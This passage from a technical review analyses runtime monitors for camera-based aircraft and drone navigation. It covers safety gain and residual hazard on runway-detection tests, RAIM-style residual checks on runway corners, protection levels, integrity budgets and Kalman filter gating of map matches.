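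$$\text{SG} = \mathbb{E}[S_{f,m} - S_f], \qquad \text{RH} = \mathbb{E}[S_{f^*} - S_{f,m}], \qquad \text{AC} = \mathbb{E}[M_f - M_{f,m}].$$

Safety gain (SG) is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the mission performance lost. Safety gain can be negative because a monitor that rejects good estimates can make a vehicle less safe.

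Computing these scores takes a simulator or a detailed model of the vehicle, so Dario and colleagues use a simpler version that treats each image separately. Let $E_i = 1$ if the network is wrong on image $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $R_i = 1$ if the monitor rejects the image and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ images,

$$\text{SG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i E_i R_i, \qquad \text{RH} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i E_i(1-R_i), \qquad \text{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-E_i)R_i.$$

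All three are now shares of the whole test set. SG and RH add up to the network's error rate $e$, and SG and AC add up to the share of images discarded, $r$. In this version safety gain cannot be negative, because a rejected good image counts only as lost availability.

A navigation filter receives only the accepted estimates, so the error rate among those matters too:

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\text{RH}}{1 - \text{SG} - \text{AC}}.$$

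Traub and colleagues call this the selective risk, and their "generalized risk" is the same as RH. The distinction matters because rejecting more images never raises RH, and lowers it whenever some of them are errors, even if the monitor chose them at random.

Random rejection makes this plain. A monitor that ignores the image and discards a share $r$ at random has, on average,

$$\text{SG} = re, \qquad \text{RH} = (1-r)e, \qquad \text{AC} = r(1-e),$$

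and the error rate among accepted images is $(1-r)e/(1-r) = e$, exactly what it was before. Random rejection therefore produces a positive safety gain and a lower residual hazard while telling the filter nothing. A useful monitor has to beat $re$.

Some published monitors catch no more errors than discarding the same number of images at random would. In one test, Guerin and colleagues fitted a monitor to the features of an image classifier and ran it on photographs that included some with altered brightness. It had a safety gain of 0.074, an availability cost of 0.154 and a residual hazard of 0.251. The gain and the cost add up to the share of images it discarded, 22.8%, and 32.5% of those were errors. The gain and the hazard add up to the share of errors among all the images, which was also 32.5%.

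### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues applied the per-image measures to runway detection. They fine-tuned YOLOv5-n, a very small object detector pretrained on general images, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it, which happened in 20.2% of the test images.

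They then placed three monitors in series. The first checked whether the aircraft was inside the approach cone of the operational design domain (ODD), the second compared simple image statistics with those of the training images (OOD), and the third checked the detector's internal signals against their usual ranges (OMS). The first three columns of figures below give their results as percentages of all test images, and the last two are calculated from them.

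| Monitors | Errors caught (SG) | Errors passed (RH) | Good images rejected (AC) | Images discarded | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 19.5 |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27.7 | 17.6 |
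| OOD + OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 27.3 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 17.7 |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls from 20.2% to 10.5%, so they catch nearly half of the errors. They also discard 41% of the images, and three quarters of those were good. The error rate among the remaining images is 0.105/0.592, or 17.7%, so the filter gets far fewer estimates, and each is only slightly more likely to be correct than before.

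Random rejection would have left that rate at 20.2%. The three monitors together discarded about 902 images and caught about 215 errors, whereas discarding the same number at random would have caught about 182. The internal-signal monitor alone discarded about 234 images and caught 88 errors, against 47 expected by chance. It therefore beat chance by more errors than the three monitors together did, while discarding about a quarter as many images.

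The other two monitors are hard to tell from chance on this test set. The ODD monitor caught about 102 errors where random rejection would average 92, and the image statistics caught 91 against 85. The number caught by random rejection would vary by seven or eight either way. The ODD result means that the detector was wrong on 22.4% of the images outside the approach cone and 19.6% of those inside it, so the specification's boundary barely separated hard images from easy ones.

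The evidence that the monitors complement each other is weaker than Dario and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They base it on the finding that a combination gains nearly as much as the sum of the separate gains. But three monitors that rejected images independently and at random, at the same rates, would reach 85% of that sum, and the real ones reached 76%. When the ODD and internal-signal monitors are already running, adding the image-statistics monitor rejects another 13.1% of the images. Of these, 17.6% are errors, the same rate as among all the images the first two monitors accept, so the third monitor rejects more images without lowering the error rate among those that remain.

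### Corrupted images and zero residual hazard

Image statistics are meant to catch degraded images, so they should not be expected to perform best on the clean test set. Dario and colleagues also applied five corruptions to all 2,212 images at three levels of severity, which gave 15 further test sets. They left out the ODD monitor because the corruptions change the picture but not the aircraft's position. The table shows percentages calculated from their results, and a dash means the monitor accepted almost nothing.

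| Corruption and level | Error rate, no monitor | OOD: images discarded | OOD: errors among accepted | OMS: images discarded | OMS: errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 28 | 81 | 23 | 15 | 25 |
| Brightness 2 | 45 | 98 | 29 | 22 | 41 |
| Brightness 3 | 61 | 100 | – | 30 | 57 |
| Defocus blur 1 | 25 | 34 | 26 | 14 | 22 |
| Defocus blur 2 | 42 | 100 | – | 21 | 41 |
| Defocus blur 3 | 62 | 100 | – | 28 | 68 |
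| Fog 1 | 24 | 40 | 26 | 13 | 22 |
| Fog 2 | 26 | 79 | 29 | 14 | 24 |
| Fog 3 | 29 | 95 | 23 | 17 | 26 |
| Frosted blur 1 | 27 | 20 | 27 | 14 | 26 |
| Frosted blur 2 | 39 | 19 | 41 | 17 | 39 |
| Frosted blur 3 | 41 | 72 | 44 | 19 | 40 |
| Gaussian noise 1 | 32 | over 99 | – | 15 | 33 |
| Gaussian noise 2 | 60 | 100 | – | 18 | 69 |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 82 | 100 | – | 13 | 89 |

The image-statistics monitor had a residual hazard of zero on six of these sets, including the heaviest brightness and all the noise. On five of the six, SG and AC add up to 1, so the monitor rejected every image, which always gives a residual hazard of zero. On the sixth, the lightest noise, it let through about four images.

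The availability cost can fall even when the monitor has not improved. As the noise grew heavier, it fell from 0.679 to 0.400 and then to 0.184, only because the detector produced fewer good answers for the monitor to discard. The monitor was discarding essentially everything at all three noise levels.

On the other nine sets, the image statistics lowered the error rate among accepted images in three and left it about the same or higher in six. They can be used to tell that a set of images is degraded, but not which images in a foggy or blurred set the detector gets wrong. The internal-signal monitor helps a little under brightness and fog but fails under noise. At the middle noise level, the detector was wrong on 60% of all images but on only 20% of those the monitor rejected. The error rate among accepted images was therefore 69%, higher than if images had been accepted at random.

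### How far the runway results carry

All the images are synthetic. The public dataset also contains real footage, but Dario and colleagues excluded it because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. A larger detector would probably make fewer errors, and those errors might be harder or easier to catch. The monitors are deliberately simple, so the results do not show the limit of what better ones could do. Each monitor also ran at only one threshold, and a different threshold would change every figure.

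A detection counted as an error unless the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 0.7 of the total area they cover, a stricter threshold than the 0.5 in DLR's flight test. For two boxes of equal size, a sideways shift of 18% of the width is enough to fail. The 20.2% therefore includes both boxes that are slightly off and runways that the detector missed altogether, and a monitor that caught only the gross errors would get little credit for it. Even a box that passes may still be too inaccurate for computing a pose.

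Some of the lost availability depends on which images are counted. About a fifth of the test images lie outside the approach cone, and the specification excludes fog, so a designer could argue that rejecting a good estimate in either case should not count as a loss. Among images inside the cone, the error rate is 19.6% before the other two monitors are applied and 17.7% after they discard about a quarter of the images. The ODD monitor also used the virtual camera's exact pose, which would not be available without GNSS.

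Dario and colleagues themselves judge the resulting availability insufficient for safety-critical use.

### When rejecting everything is the right answer

Whether to discard a whole class of images depends on what each mistake costs. Let $C_E$ be the cost of acting on a wrong estimate and $C_G$ the cost of losing a good one. If a share $p$ of the estimates is wrong, rejecting them all is better than accepting them all when

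$$p\,C_E > (1-p)\,C_G, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{C_G}{C_E} < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Under the heaviest noise, $p$ is 0.816, so rejecting every estimate is worthwhile unless losing a good estimate does more than 4.4 times as much harm as using a bad one. The limit is 1.5 under the heaviest brightness and 0.41 under the heaviest fog, where the detector is still right on 71% of images.

When the crew can abort a landing, $C_G$ is small. The aircraft climbs away, burns some fuel and tries again or diverts, provided it has another way to navigate. A wrong runway position near the ground could destroy the aircraft, so rejecting 95% of foggy images is reasonable. Dario and colleagues also defend the high rejection rates by arguing that such corruptions are rare. That is true across a fleet over a year, but an aircraft that flies into fog may get only foggy images for the rest of the approach.

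With no other source of position, $C_G$ grows with every rejected fix. At the 4% inertial drift that Train García and colleagues measured, an aircraft is 400 m off after 10 km without a correction. That error is larger than many wrong map matches would cause, and a filter that also receives good matches may recover from an occasional bad one. A monitor that rejects every image in fog therefore discards a source that was right most of the time and leaves the aircraft on inertial navigation, whose error is certain to grow.

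The per-image figures don't reflect this because they don't depend on the order of the images. Discarding four frames in ten on every flight reduces availability as much as discarding every frame on four flights in ten. In the first case the filter waits a fraction of a second longer for its next correction, but on the four flights with no usable frames it may never get one. Rejections tend to come in long runs because successive frames look alike.

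Guerin and colleagues measured how much a monitor's per-image results can differ from its results for the whole vehicle. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car, and a monitor stopped the car whenever the contrast was too low or the detections were inconsistent from frame to frame. Across 53 runs with various image faults, the per-image figures looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of those accidents. It also reduced the car's driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the run.

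An overly cautious monitor can make a drone less safe. In the emergency-landing tests described earlier, if the monitor rejected every proposed landing zone, the drone stopped its motors and came down by parachute wherever it was. Guerin and colleagues tried a stricter version that also rejected zones where the network was unsure whether the ground was safe. On images with shifted pixels, the stricter version rejected 81% of unsafe zones, up from 70%, but it also rejected 25% of safe zones, up from 14%. The safety gain, measured by the hazard where the drone landed, fell from 0.134 to 0.053. The stricter version did better only on the images with altered brightness.

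## Checking estimates against known geometry

A camera system that navigates by a runway can check its estimates against the runway's exact shape and size, which the monitors described so far do not use. If the four corners marked by the network could not belong to that runway from any viewpoint, at least one of them is wrong, even if the image looks ordinary and the network's confidence is high. Satellite receivers have used the same kind of consistency check for decades, and most of the terms come from satellite navigation.

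### Alert limits, protection levels and RAIM

The alert limit is the largest position error an operation can tolerate. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter from Stanford University, gives 40 m horizontally and 35 m vertically for LPV-200, a type of satellite-guided approach. An aircraft does not know its actual error, so it compares the limit with a protection level, a computed bound that the error should exceed without warning only with a very small, specified probability. With a horizontal protection level of 25 m, the aircraft may fly the approach, whether its actual error is 2 m or 20 m. If the protection level rises to 50 m, the system must declare the position unusable, even if the actual error is only 2 m.

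Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning arrives in time, which for LPV-200 means within six seconds.

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) looks for faults by checking whether satellite measurements agree with each other. A receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so measurements from four satellites always fit some position perfectly. A fifth satellite can reveal a disagreement but not which satellite is at fault, because any four of the five still fit perfectly. Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* therefore gives minimums of five satellites to detect a fault and six to exclude the faulty one.

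*Advanced RAIM* illustrates the test with two measurements of a single coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1. If they read 0 and 10, the best estimate is 5. The difference between two such measurements has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so a difference of 10 is about seven standard deviations, and at least one measurement is almost certainly faulty. But if both measurements had the same error of 10 units, they would agree and the test would miss the error.

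In the chapter, a "wide fault" is one that affects many satellites of one constellation. In the worst case, the faulty measurements all agree on the same wrong position, so comparing them with each other cannot reveal the fault. Russia's GLONASS has had two wide faults. Aviation can tolerate such faults because a second constellation, such as GPS or Galileo, is very unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time, but a camera looking at one runway has no comparable second source to check against.

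### From satellites to runway corners

In August 2025 Valentin and colleagues, at Stanford University and Airbus, applied RAIM to runway corners. Their network marks each corner at image coordinates $(u_i, v_i)$ and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. A solver finds the pose that best fits the marks, giving less weight to the uncertain ones. The software then projects the runway's surveyed corners into the image from that pose, which gives the points $(\hat u_i, \hat v_i)$. The test adds up the squared residuals, each measured in predicted standard deviations:

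$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left[\frac{(u_i-\hat u_i)^2}{\sigma_{u,i}^2} + \frac{(v_i-\hat v_i)^2}{\sigma_{v,i}^2}\right].$$

If the corner errors are small, independent, and follow the Gaussian distributions the network predicts, $q$ follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of measured coordinates minus the number of quantities the solver adjusts to fit them. Four corners give eight coordinates and the pose has six adjustable quantities, so there are two degrees of freedom.

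With two degrees of freedom, the probability that a fault-free frame gives a value above $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. For a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per frame, the threshold is therefore

$$t = -2\ln 0.001 \approx 13.8.$$

At 30 frames a second, an alarm rate of 0.001 per frame gives an alarm about every 33 seconds on average. Successive frames are not independent, so the alarms would come in clusters, but the average rate would be the same. That rate is far too high if every alarm ends the approach, though an occasional alarm does little harm if the navigation filter only skips a frame.

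The monitor should reject a frame when $q$ is large, as described in the paper's text, but the inequality in the printed algorithm is reversed. The algorithm computes the chi-squared probability density at $q$ and rejects the frame if the density exceeds a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-q/2}$, which is highest at $q = 0$, so the printed rule would reject the best fits and accept the worst.

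With four corners, the monitor can detect a fault but can't identify which corner is wrong, just as a satellite receiver can detect a fault but not locate it with five satellites. If the monitor leaves out any one corner, some pose can fit the six coordinates of the remaining three exactly, so the fit can't show whether the faulty corner was removed. The monitor therefore has to reject all four corners.

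### The test with a misplaced runway end

Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 runway images from *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) for training and 1,261 for validation. They cropped each image to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway and compared two ways of locating the runway's corners. One passes the network's features through a fully connected layer. The other computes a weighted average over image locations, like the runway network with 256 patches described earlier.

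| Network | Mean error, fully connected layer | Mean error, weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

All the models ran at 30 to 60 frames per second on a consumer laptop. If the runway did not fit into the crop, the researchers halved the image's resolution until it did. The errors are measured in pixels of the reduced image, so an error of one pixel can correspond to two, four or more pixels in the original.

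They tested the monitor on the ResNet18 version with the weighted average. Its predicted uncertainties were close to calibrated but slightly too small, and the paper suggests enlarging every standard deviation by about 20%. That correction matters more than it may seem. If the true standard deviations are 1.2 times the stated ones, $q$ is too large by a factor of 1.44. The false-alarm rate at a threshold of 13.8 then rises from 0.1% to about 0.8%, or one alarm every four seconds. Overstating the uncertainty has the opposite effect: fewer false alarms, but more missed faults. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round and recommends slight underconfidence for its greater sensitivity.)

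On the validation images, the values of $q$ closely followed the theoretical distribution. The researchers then moved the far end of the runway by 184 m in every image to imitate a common mistake, in which the network places the far end too close. The values of $q$ for these images were clearly separate from the normal ones. No aircraft position makes a runway of the recorded length look 184 m shorter while the near corners stay in place, so the solver could not find a good fit.

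This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but it does not test the method on naturally unfamiliar images. The fault was artificial, of one type and size, and the network's underlying predictions were good. In fog or over snow, the network might misplace all four corners at once, and its stated uncertainties might be wrong too. The researchers also split the images at random, so pictures of the same runway could fall on both sides.

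The experiment also could not test whether the network would choose the wrong runway. The crops were already centred on the right part of the image and, as Bougacha and colleagues point out, the first version of LARD covered only airports with a single runway.

### Errors that fit another pose

The residual test cannot detect corner errors that are all consistent with the same wrong pose, whatever the threshold. Let $\pi(X_i; T)$ be the point where corner $X_i$ appears from pose $T$. Suppose the aircraft is at pose $T$, but the network marks the corners where they would appear from a different pose $T'$, so that $y_i = \pi(X_i; T')$. The solver minimizes the sum of squared residuals, which reaches its lowest possible value, zero, at $T'$. The solver therefore returns $T'$ with $q = 0$, the best possible score.

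A parallel runway of the same dimensions produces exactly this error. Let the vector $s$ lead from the intended runway to the other one, so that the other runway's corners are at $X_i + s$. What a camera records depends only on where the corners are relative to it. For a camera with orientation $R$ at position $p$,

$$\pi(X_i + s;\, R,\, p) = \pi(X_i;\, R,\, p - s).$$

If the network marks the other runway perfectly and the solver uses the coordinates of the intended one, the estimated position is $p - s$. If the runways are 400 m apart, an aircraft lined up with the intended runway appears to be 400 m off to the side. The autopilot would fly 400 m the other way to correct this and line the aircraft up with the wrong runway, while the residuals stay at zero.

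Runways of different sizes can be confused if they have the same proportions. A runway 3,000 m long and 50 m wide looks the same from 2,000 m away as one 2,700 m long and 45 m wide looks from 1,800 m away, if the aircraft is 10% lower in the second case. Confusing the two gives a distance error of 200 m and no residual. A rectangle also looks the same after half a turn, so software that swaps the two ends of the runway gets a perfect fit with the heading reversed, although a compass would reveal the error.

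The solver can also introduce an error. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022), a survey, shows a simulation in which the solver started from a poor initial guess and settled on a wrong pose, even though all five points were perfectly measured and correctly matched. According to the survey, the residuals at such a false solution can be nearly as small as at the true one.

For small errors, linear algebra shows how much the test can detect. Let $H$ be the matrix that describes how the eight coordinates respond to small changes in the six pose quantities, with every coordinate measured in standard deviations. An error $e$ in the marks leaves the residual

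$$r = (I - HH^{\dagger})\,e, \qquad H^{\dagger} = (H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}.$$

An error of the form $e = H\delta$ looks the same as a change of pose $\delta$. Since $H^{\dagger}H = I$, the residual is $H\delta - H\delta = 0$. Errors in six of the eight independent directions have this form, so the residual cannot reveal them. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* that the protection level is infinite unless there is some restriction on which corners can fail.

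### Correlated errors and misleading majorities

Errors can go undetected even if they do not exactly match another pose. Valentin and colleagues note that their monitor gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can leave no residual.

A camera calibration error is a simple example. Bruvik and colleagues simulate an aircraft 1 km from a runway 3 km long, with a focal length of about 7,350 pixels and a standard deviation of one pixel in each coordinate. In this setup, if every mark is 13 pixels too far to the right, the picture is almost the same as if the camera had turned by 0.1°, so the solver returns a heading that is 0.1° off, with practically no residual.

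The result changes if inertial sensors supply the orientation and the solver adjusts only the position. To move the near corners by 13 pixels, the solver has to shift the estimated position sideways by about 1.8 m. Moving the far corners by the same amount takes about 7 m, because they are four times as far away. The best compromise leaves the far corners about 9 pixels off, and $q$ is roughly 170. With five degrees of freedom, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.001 is 20.5, so the monitor easily detects the error.

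Many camera errors are systematic and shared across points. According to *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, feature detectors often place a large share of the points, sometimes more than half, with a fixed bias that depends on the local lighting. Repeating the measurement does not average this bias out. Methods that trust the majority can increase the error. If 60% of the points share the same large bias, a method that discards the minority removes the good points.

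*A Framework for Integrity Monitoring for Positioning through Graph-based SLAM Optimization* (Bekkers and Engwerda, 2025) shows this happening with a real camera. The visual odometry used random sample consensus, a standard method that looks for a large group of points consistent with a single movement and discards the rest. As a cyclist rode through the picture, the method kept the points on the cyclist and discarded those on the pavement. The remaining points agreed with each other, but they reflected the cyclist's movement as well as the camera's.

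Bekkers and Engwerda's remedy is to run the method again on the discarded points and keep both answers as hypotheses. In a simulation without measurement noise, the correct path and the false one both had a residual of exactly zero. The false path acquired a residual only when the vehicle returned to its starting point and software recognised the place. An aircraft may not return to its starting point soon enough, or at all, and Bekkers and Engwerda say that time-critical uses need another sensor.

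### Protection levels and extra landmarks

A position estimate can pass the residual test and still have a large error, because passing shows only that any fault is small enough, or well enough hidden, to stay under the threshold. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) explains how a receiver bounds this error. For each satellite, the receiver calculates the slope, which is the number of metres of position error that accompany a given amount of residual. A fault in the satellite with the steepest slope is the most dangerous, because it can move the position furthest before the test detects it.

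Bruvik and colleagues do the same for runway points. Along each axis the protection level is

$$\text{PL} = g\,\lambda + k\,\sigma.$$

The first term covers an undetected fault, where $g$ is the steepest slope for any point that might be faulty and $\lambda$ is the residual size, in standard deviations, that the test could miss with the permitted probability. The second term covers ordinary noise, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the position and $k$ is a multiplier set by the risk budget. Their settings give $\lambda$ as about 7 and $k$ as about 4.6.

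For an aircraft 1 km from the runway and 150 m above it, the protection level along the runway depends heavily on the number of points:

| Points on the runway | Degrees of freedom left | Protection level along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | over 400 m |
| 20 | 34 | about 32 m |
| 30 | 54 | under 26 m |

Four corners therefore give a protection level far above the 40 m alert limit of LPV-200. Distance along the runway is hard to measure on approach because moving forward and pitching the camera shift the image in nearly the same way. Knowing the orientation again helps, reducing the protection level along the runway at 2 km with four corners from over 700 m to under 140 m. The lateral and vertical levels fall from tens of metres to about 2.5 m and 6 m, respectively.

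These figures rest on simulated noise and on a total integrity risk of $10^{-5}$, fifty times what *Advanced RAIM* gives for an LPV-200 approach. They also assume that each point fails independently, once in 10,000 frames. Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured that rate for a neural network.

The assumption that corners fail independently is more doubtful. Detecting a fault requires at least three good points, so with four corners the method covers only one bad corner at a time. If failures are independent, two corners fail together in about 6 of every 100 million frames, which is negligible. But haze over the far end of a runway can affect both far corners. If that happened once in 10,000 frames, these uncovered faults alone would occur ten times as often as the whole risk budget allows. The test caught the 184 m fault, which involved two corners, but it would miss others.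 Holding the two near corners fixed in the image constrains four of the six pose quantities, so the pose can still change in two independent ways, and each moves the far corners to positions that fit the runway's geometry perfectly.

With five or more points, the system can cover two simultaneous faults, but the protection level is somewhat higher. The location of the extra points also matters. Twenty points along the edges of the wrong runway all shift by the same vector $s$, so they agree with each other as perfectly as four would. To detect this mistake, the system needs landmarks that differ between the runways, such as a taxiway on one side, a terminal building or the painted letters L and R.

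Ground markings on airfields often repeat, as Choate and Rife (2026) note in *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement*, so they can be poor landmarks. Their method for taxiing aircraft joins patches from several camera images into a view from above. It then shifts each patch over a satellite image, one pixel at a time, and compares the brightness at every pixel. It tries at least 441 shifts per patch, so it can flag a match as ambiguous when several shifts fit almost equally well. Choate and Rife have tested the method only on a university football field, where drift in joining the images limited its accuracy. In its basic form, the search reached only about 76 cm in each direction, so it would miss a similar marking further away.

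### Integrity budgets for hybrid systems

An airliner would use a camera together with satellite positioning, and designers have to divide the permitted risk between the two. In *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* (2026), Thys, Macabiau and colleagues worked out such a budget for precision approaches. They argue against feeding everything into one filter, because every way the camera can fail would then use up part of the integrity budget, and satellite positioning would have to meet a stricter requirement than it does today.

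The design keeps two separate navigation solutions. One uses GNSS, inertial sensors and a barometric altimeter, and the other replaces GNSS with the camera. The aircraft follows the first until the system marks GNSS as out of service, then switches to the second.

This greatly relaxes the requirement for continuity, the probability of finishing the approach without losing guidance, because the aircraft loses guidance only if both sources fail. Thys and colleagues allow a GNSS failure in 1 approach per 1,000 and a combined failure in 8 per 100,000, so the camera can fail in 8% of approaches. They assign 5% to weather in which the camera sees nothing and 3% to false alarms. In an area with jamming, however, GNSS has already failed, and the aircraft would lose guidance on about one approach in twelve.

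The continuity requirement covers the last 15 seconds of the approach. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and there is one check per second, as Thys and colleagues assume, the chance of at least one false alarm in that time is 1.5%, which is within the 3% limit. With 30 independent checks per second, the chance rises to 36%.

For integrity, each solution gets the full allowance of $2\times10^{-7}$ per approach. On the camera side, $4\times10^{-8}$ covers unusually large noise, and the rest covers misplaced or wrongly identified landmarks. The article prints the rest as $1.6\times10^{-8}$, but the two parts add up only if it is $1.6\times10^{-7}$. Thys and colleagues assume that such landmark faults occur in $1.6\times10^{-4}$ of approaches, so the monitor may miss at most

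$$\frac{1.6\times10^{-7}}{1.6\times10^{-4}} = 0.001$$

of them. The assumed fault rate is slightly more cautious than one from earlier research, but no airline has the years of camera data that would confirm it. If landmark faults occurred in 1% of approaches, the monitor could miss only 16 in a million.

Data for estimating such errors are scarce because nobody can safely provoke them on real approaches, and public runway datasets consist mainly of separate images. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that produces continuous stereo images and inertial readings for whole approaches, with the true position known at every moment. Users can add sensor errors, bad weather or wrong runway data and measure how far the marked points move. Such a simulator can show how large the errors become in fog, but data on how often an aircraft meets that fog must come from elsewhere.

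A permitted miss rate of one in a thousand is also of little use for errors that leave no residual, because the monitor misses all of them. To stay within the budget, the system would have to mistake a matching parallel runway for the correct one less than about once in six million approaches. Thys and colleagues list landmarks from the wrong runway among the main threats to integrity, and suggest using a position estimate from another source to limit where in the image the software searches for the runway.

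## Checking estimates against inertial sensors, maps and motion

Residual tests within one image miss errors that all fit the same wrong pose, so detecting them requires evidence from outside the image. GNSS provides this evidence on an ordinary flight. Without GNSS, an aircraft still has inertial sensors, stored maps and a record of its earlier fixes, usually a barometer, and often a radar or laser altimeter. Any of these can reveal an error in a camera estimate if its own error is small enough and has a different cause.

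### Monitors that need GNSS themselves

Some published monitors would lose their input when satellite signals fail. In the operational design domain (ODD) monitor that Torens and colleagues built for DLR's test drone, this affects the height check as well as the geofence. The flight controller supplies an altitude above the WGS-84 ellipsoid, the smooth surface that GPS uses as its zero level. Software looks up the ground elevation at the drone's GPS position on a stored terrain map and subtracts it from that altitude. Jamming removes the altitude, and an error in horizontal position makes the software subtract the elevation of the wrong place. On ground that rises 10 m in every 100 m, a horizontal error of 200 m can change the computed height by 20 m, while the permitted band, from 20 to 50 m, is only 30 m wide.

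Without GNSS, the approach-cone monitor of Dario and colleagues could still check roll, pitch and yaw with inertial sensors, but not position.

Checking the camera's own position estimate instead would be circular. Suppose an aircraft two nautical miles out has lined up with the wrong one of two parallel runways 400 m apart. It is about 6° off the approach path to the intended runway, more than the 4° the cone allows. But if the network mistakes the runway straight ahead for the intended one, the estimated position is exactly on the approach path and the monitor accepts it. The check would still reject an impossible position, such as one below ground.

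### How quickly inertial uncertainty grows

Inertial sensors don't depend on the scenery at all, which makes them the most useful check on a camera until their drift grows too large. If the accelerometer has a constant unknown bias with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, the position uncertainty after a time $t$ without corrections is

$$\sigma_{\text{inertial}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_b\,t^2,$$

ignoring all other errors. A bias uncertainty of 0.1 milli-g, one ten-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, gives 1.8 m after one minute and 177 m after ten. A tilt error of only 0.006° has the same effect. A gyroscope bias makes the tilt error itself grow, so the position error rises with the cube of time. At 0.1° per hour, it is 0.2 m after one minute and about 170 m after ten.

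Better sensors extend the useful time but cost more. Martens's *Visual Odometry Fusion with GNSS/IMU Localization of UAVs in Urban Areas* gives typical accelerometer biases of more than 0.03 m/s² for consumer-grade units costing about €8, and 0.0003 m/s² for aviation-grade units costing about €80,000. Left uncorrected for ten minutes, these biases would produce position errors of 5.4 km and 54 m. A navigation filter can estimate and remove much of a bias while it still has good position fixes, so the error after GNSS fails depends on the bias that remains.

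Martens also drove a car through a city for three minutes with a consumer-grade inertial unit and a single camera, and processed the recordings afterwards. The position estimated from the inertial sensors alone ended up 1.9 km off on a 1.33 km route. Combining them with visual odometry kept the error below 70 m.

### The innovation test

A Kalman filter's gate compares the innovation $\nu$, the difference between a measurement $z$ and its prediction $Hx$, with its expected covariance $S$:

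$$\nu = z - Hx, \qquad S = HPH^{\top} + R.$$

The test rejects a measurement if the innovation is too large for its covariance:

$$\nu^{\top} S^{-1} \nu > \gamma.$$

Designers can set the threshold $\gamma$ from a chi-squared distribution, as in the residual test on runway corners. Here the number of degrees of freedom equals the number of components in the measurement. With one component, $\gamma = 9$ rejects innovations beyond three standard deviations, which occur in 0.27% of good measurements. With two horizontal coordinates, the same threshold rejects 1.1% of good measurements.

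Along one axis, the three-sigma gate for a map match is

$$|\nu| \le 3\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{inertial}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{visual}}^2}.$$

The table uses the 0.1 milli-g accelerometer and a visual error of 5 m, and assumes that the network returns a false match 400 m from the predicted position.

| Time since the last correction | Inertial uncertainty | Gate | False match at 400 m |
|---|---|---|---|
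| 1 minute | 1.8 m | 16 m | Rejected |
| 5 minutes | 44 m | 133 m | Rejected |
| 8 minutes | 113 m | 339 m | Rejected |
| 10 minutes | 177 m | 530 m | Accepted |

The false match starts to pass after about 8 minutes and 40 seconds. It would start to pass after about a minute and a half with the consumer-grade bias, and after nearly 16 minutes with the aviation-grade bias.

After ten minutes the prediction may easily be 100 or 200 m off, and a gate still set at 16 m would reject about 93% of correct matches. The gate has to widen because the inertial sensors can no longer distinguish a correct match from a false one 400 m away.

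This also affects where to set the anomaly threshold for a monitor upstream of the filter. When the monitor wrongly rejects a good match, the filter loses a correction and its gate keeps widening until it accepts another match. If the monitor rejects every match for ten minutes over hazy ground, the innovation test becomes too weak to check the first match the monitor lets through.

### How a wrong fix takes over the filter

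After ten minutes, the filter in this example gives almost no weight to its prediction, so accepting the false match moves the estimate by almost 400 m. The stated uncertainty then falls from 177 m to 5 m, and the gate shrinks to about 21 m. A correct match a moment later would lie about 400 m from the new estimate, so the filter would reject it, but it would accept another match near the false position.

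The error also spreads to the filter's other estimates. In this simple model, only an accelerometer bias can explain a 400 m discrepancy after ten minutes, so the filter changes its bias estimate by about 0.23 milli-g and its velocity estimate by 1.3 m/s. If the prediction was correct, both changes are errors, and the position error grows from 400 to 484 m after another minute without fixes.

As a precaution, the system can keep rejected fixes for a while instead of deleting them. If several agree with each other and with the measured motion between them, the filter's own estimate may be wrong. The system can also run two filters, one that has accepted the doubtful match and one that has not, until later evidence shows which is right.

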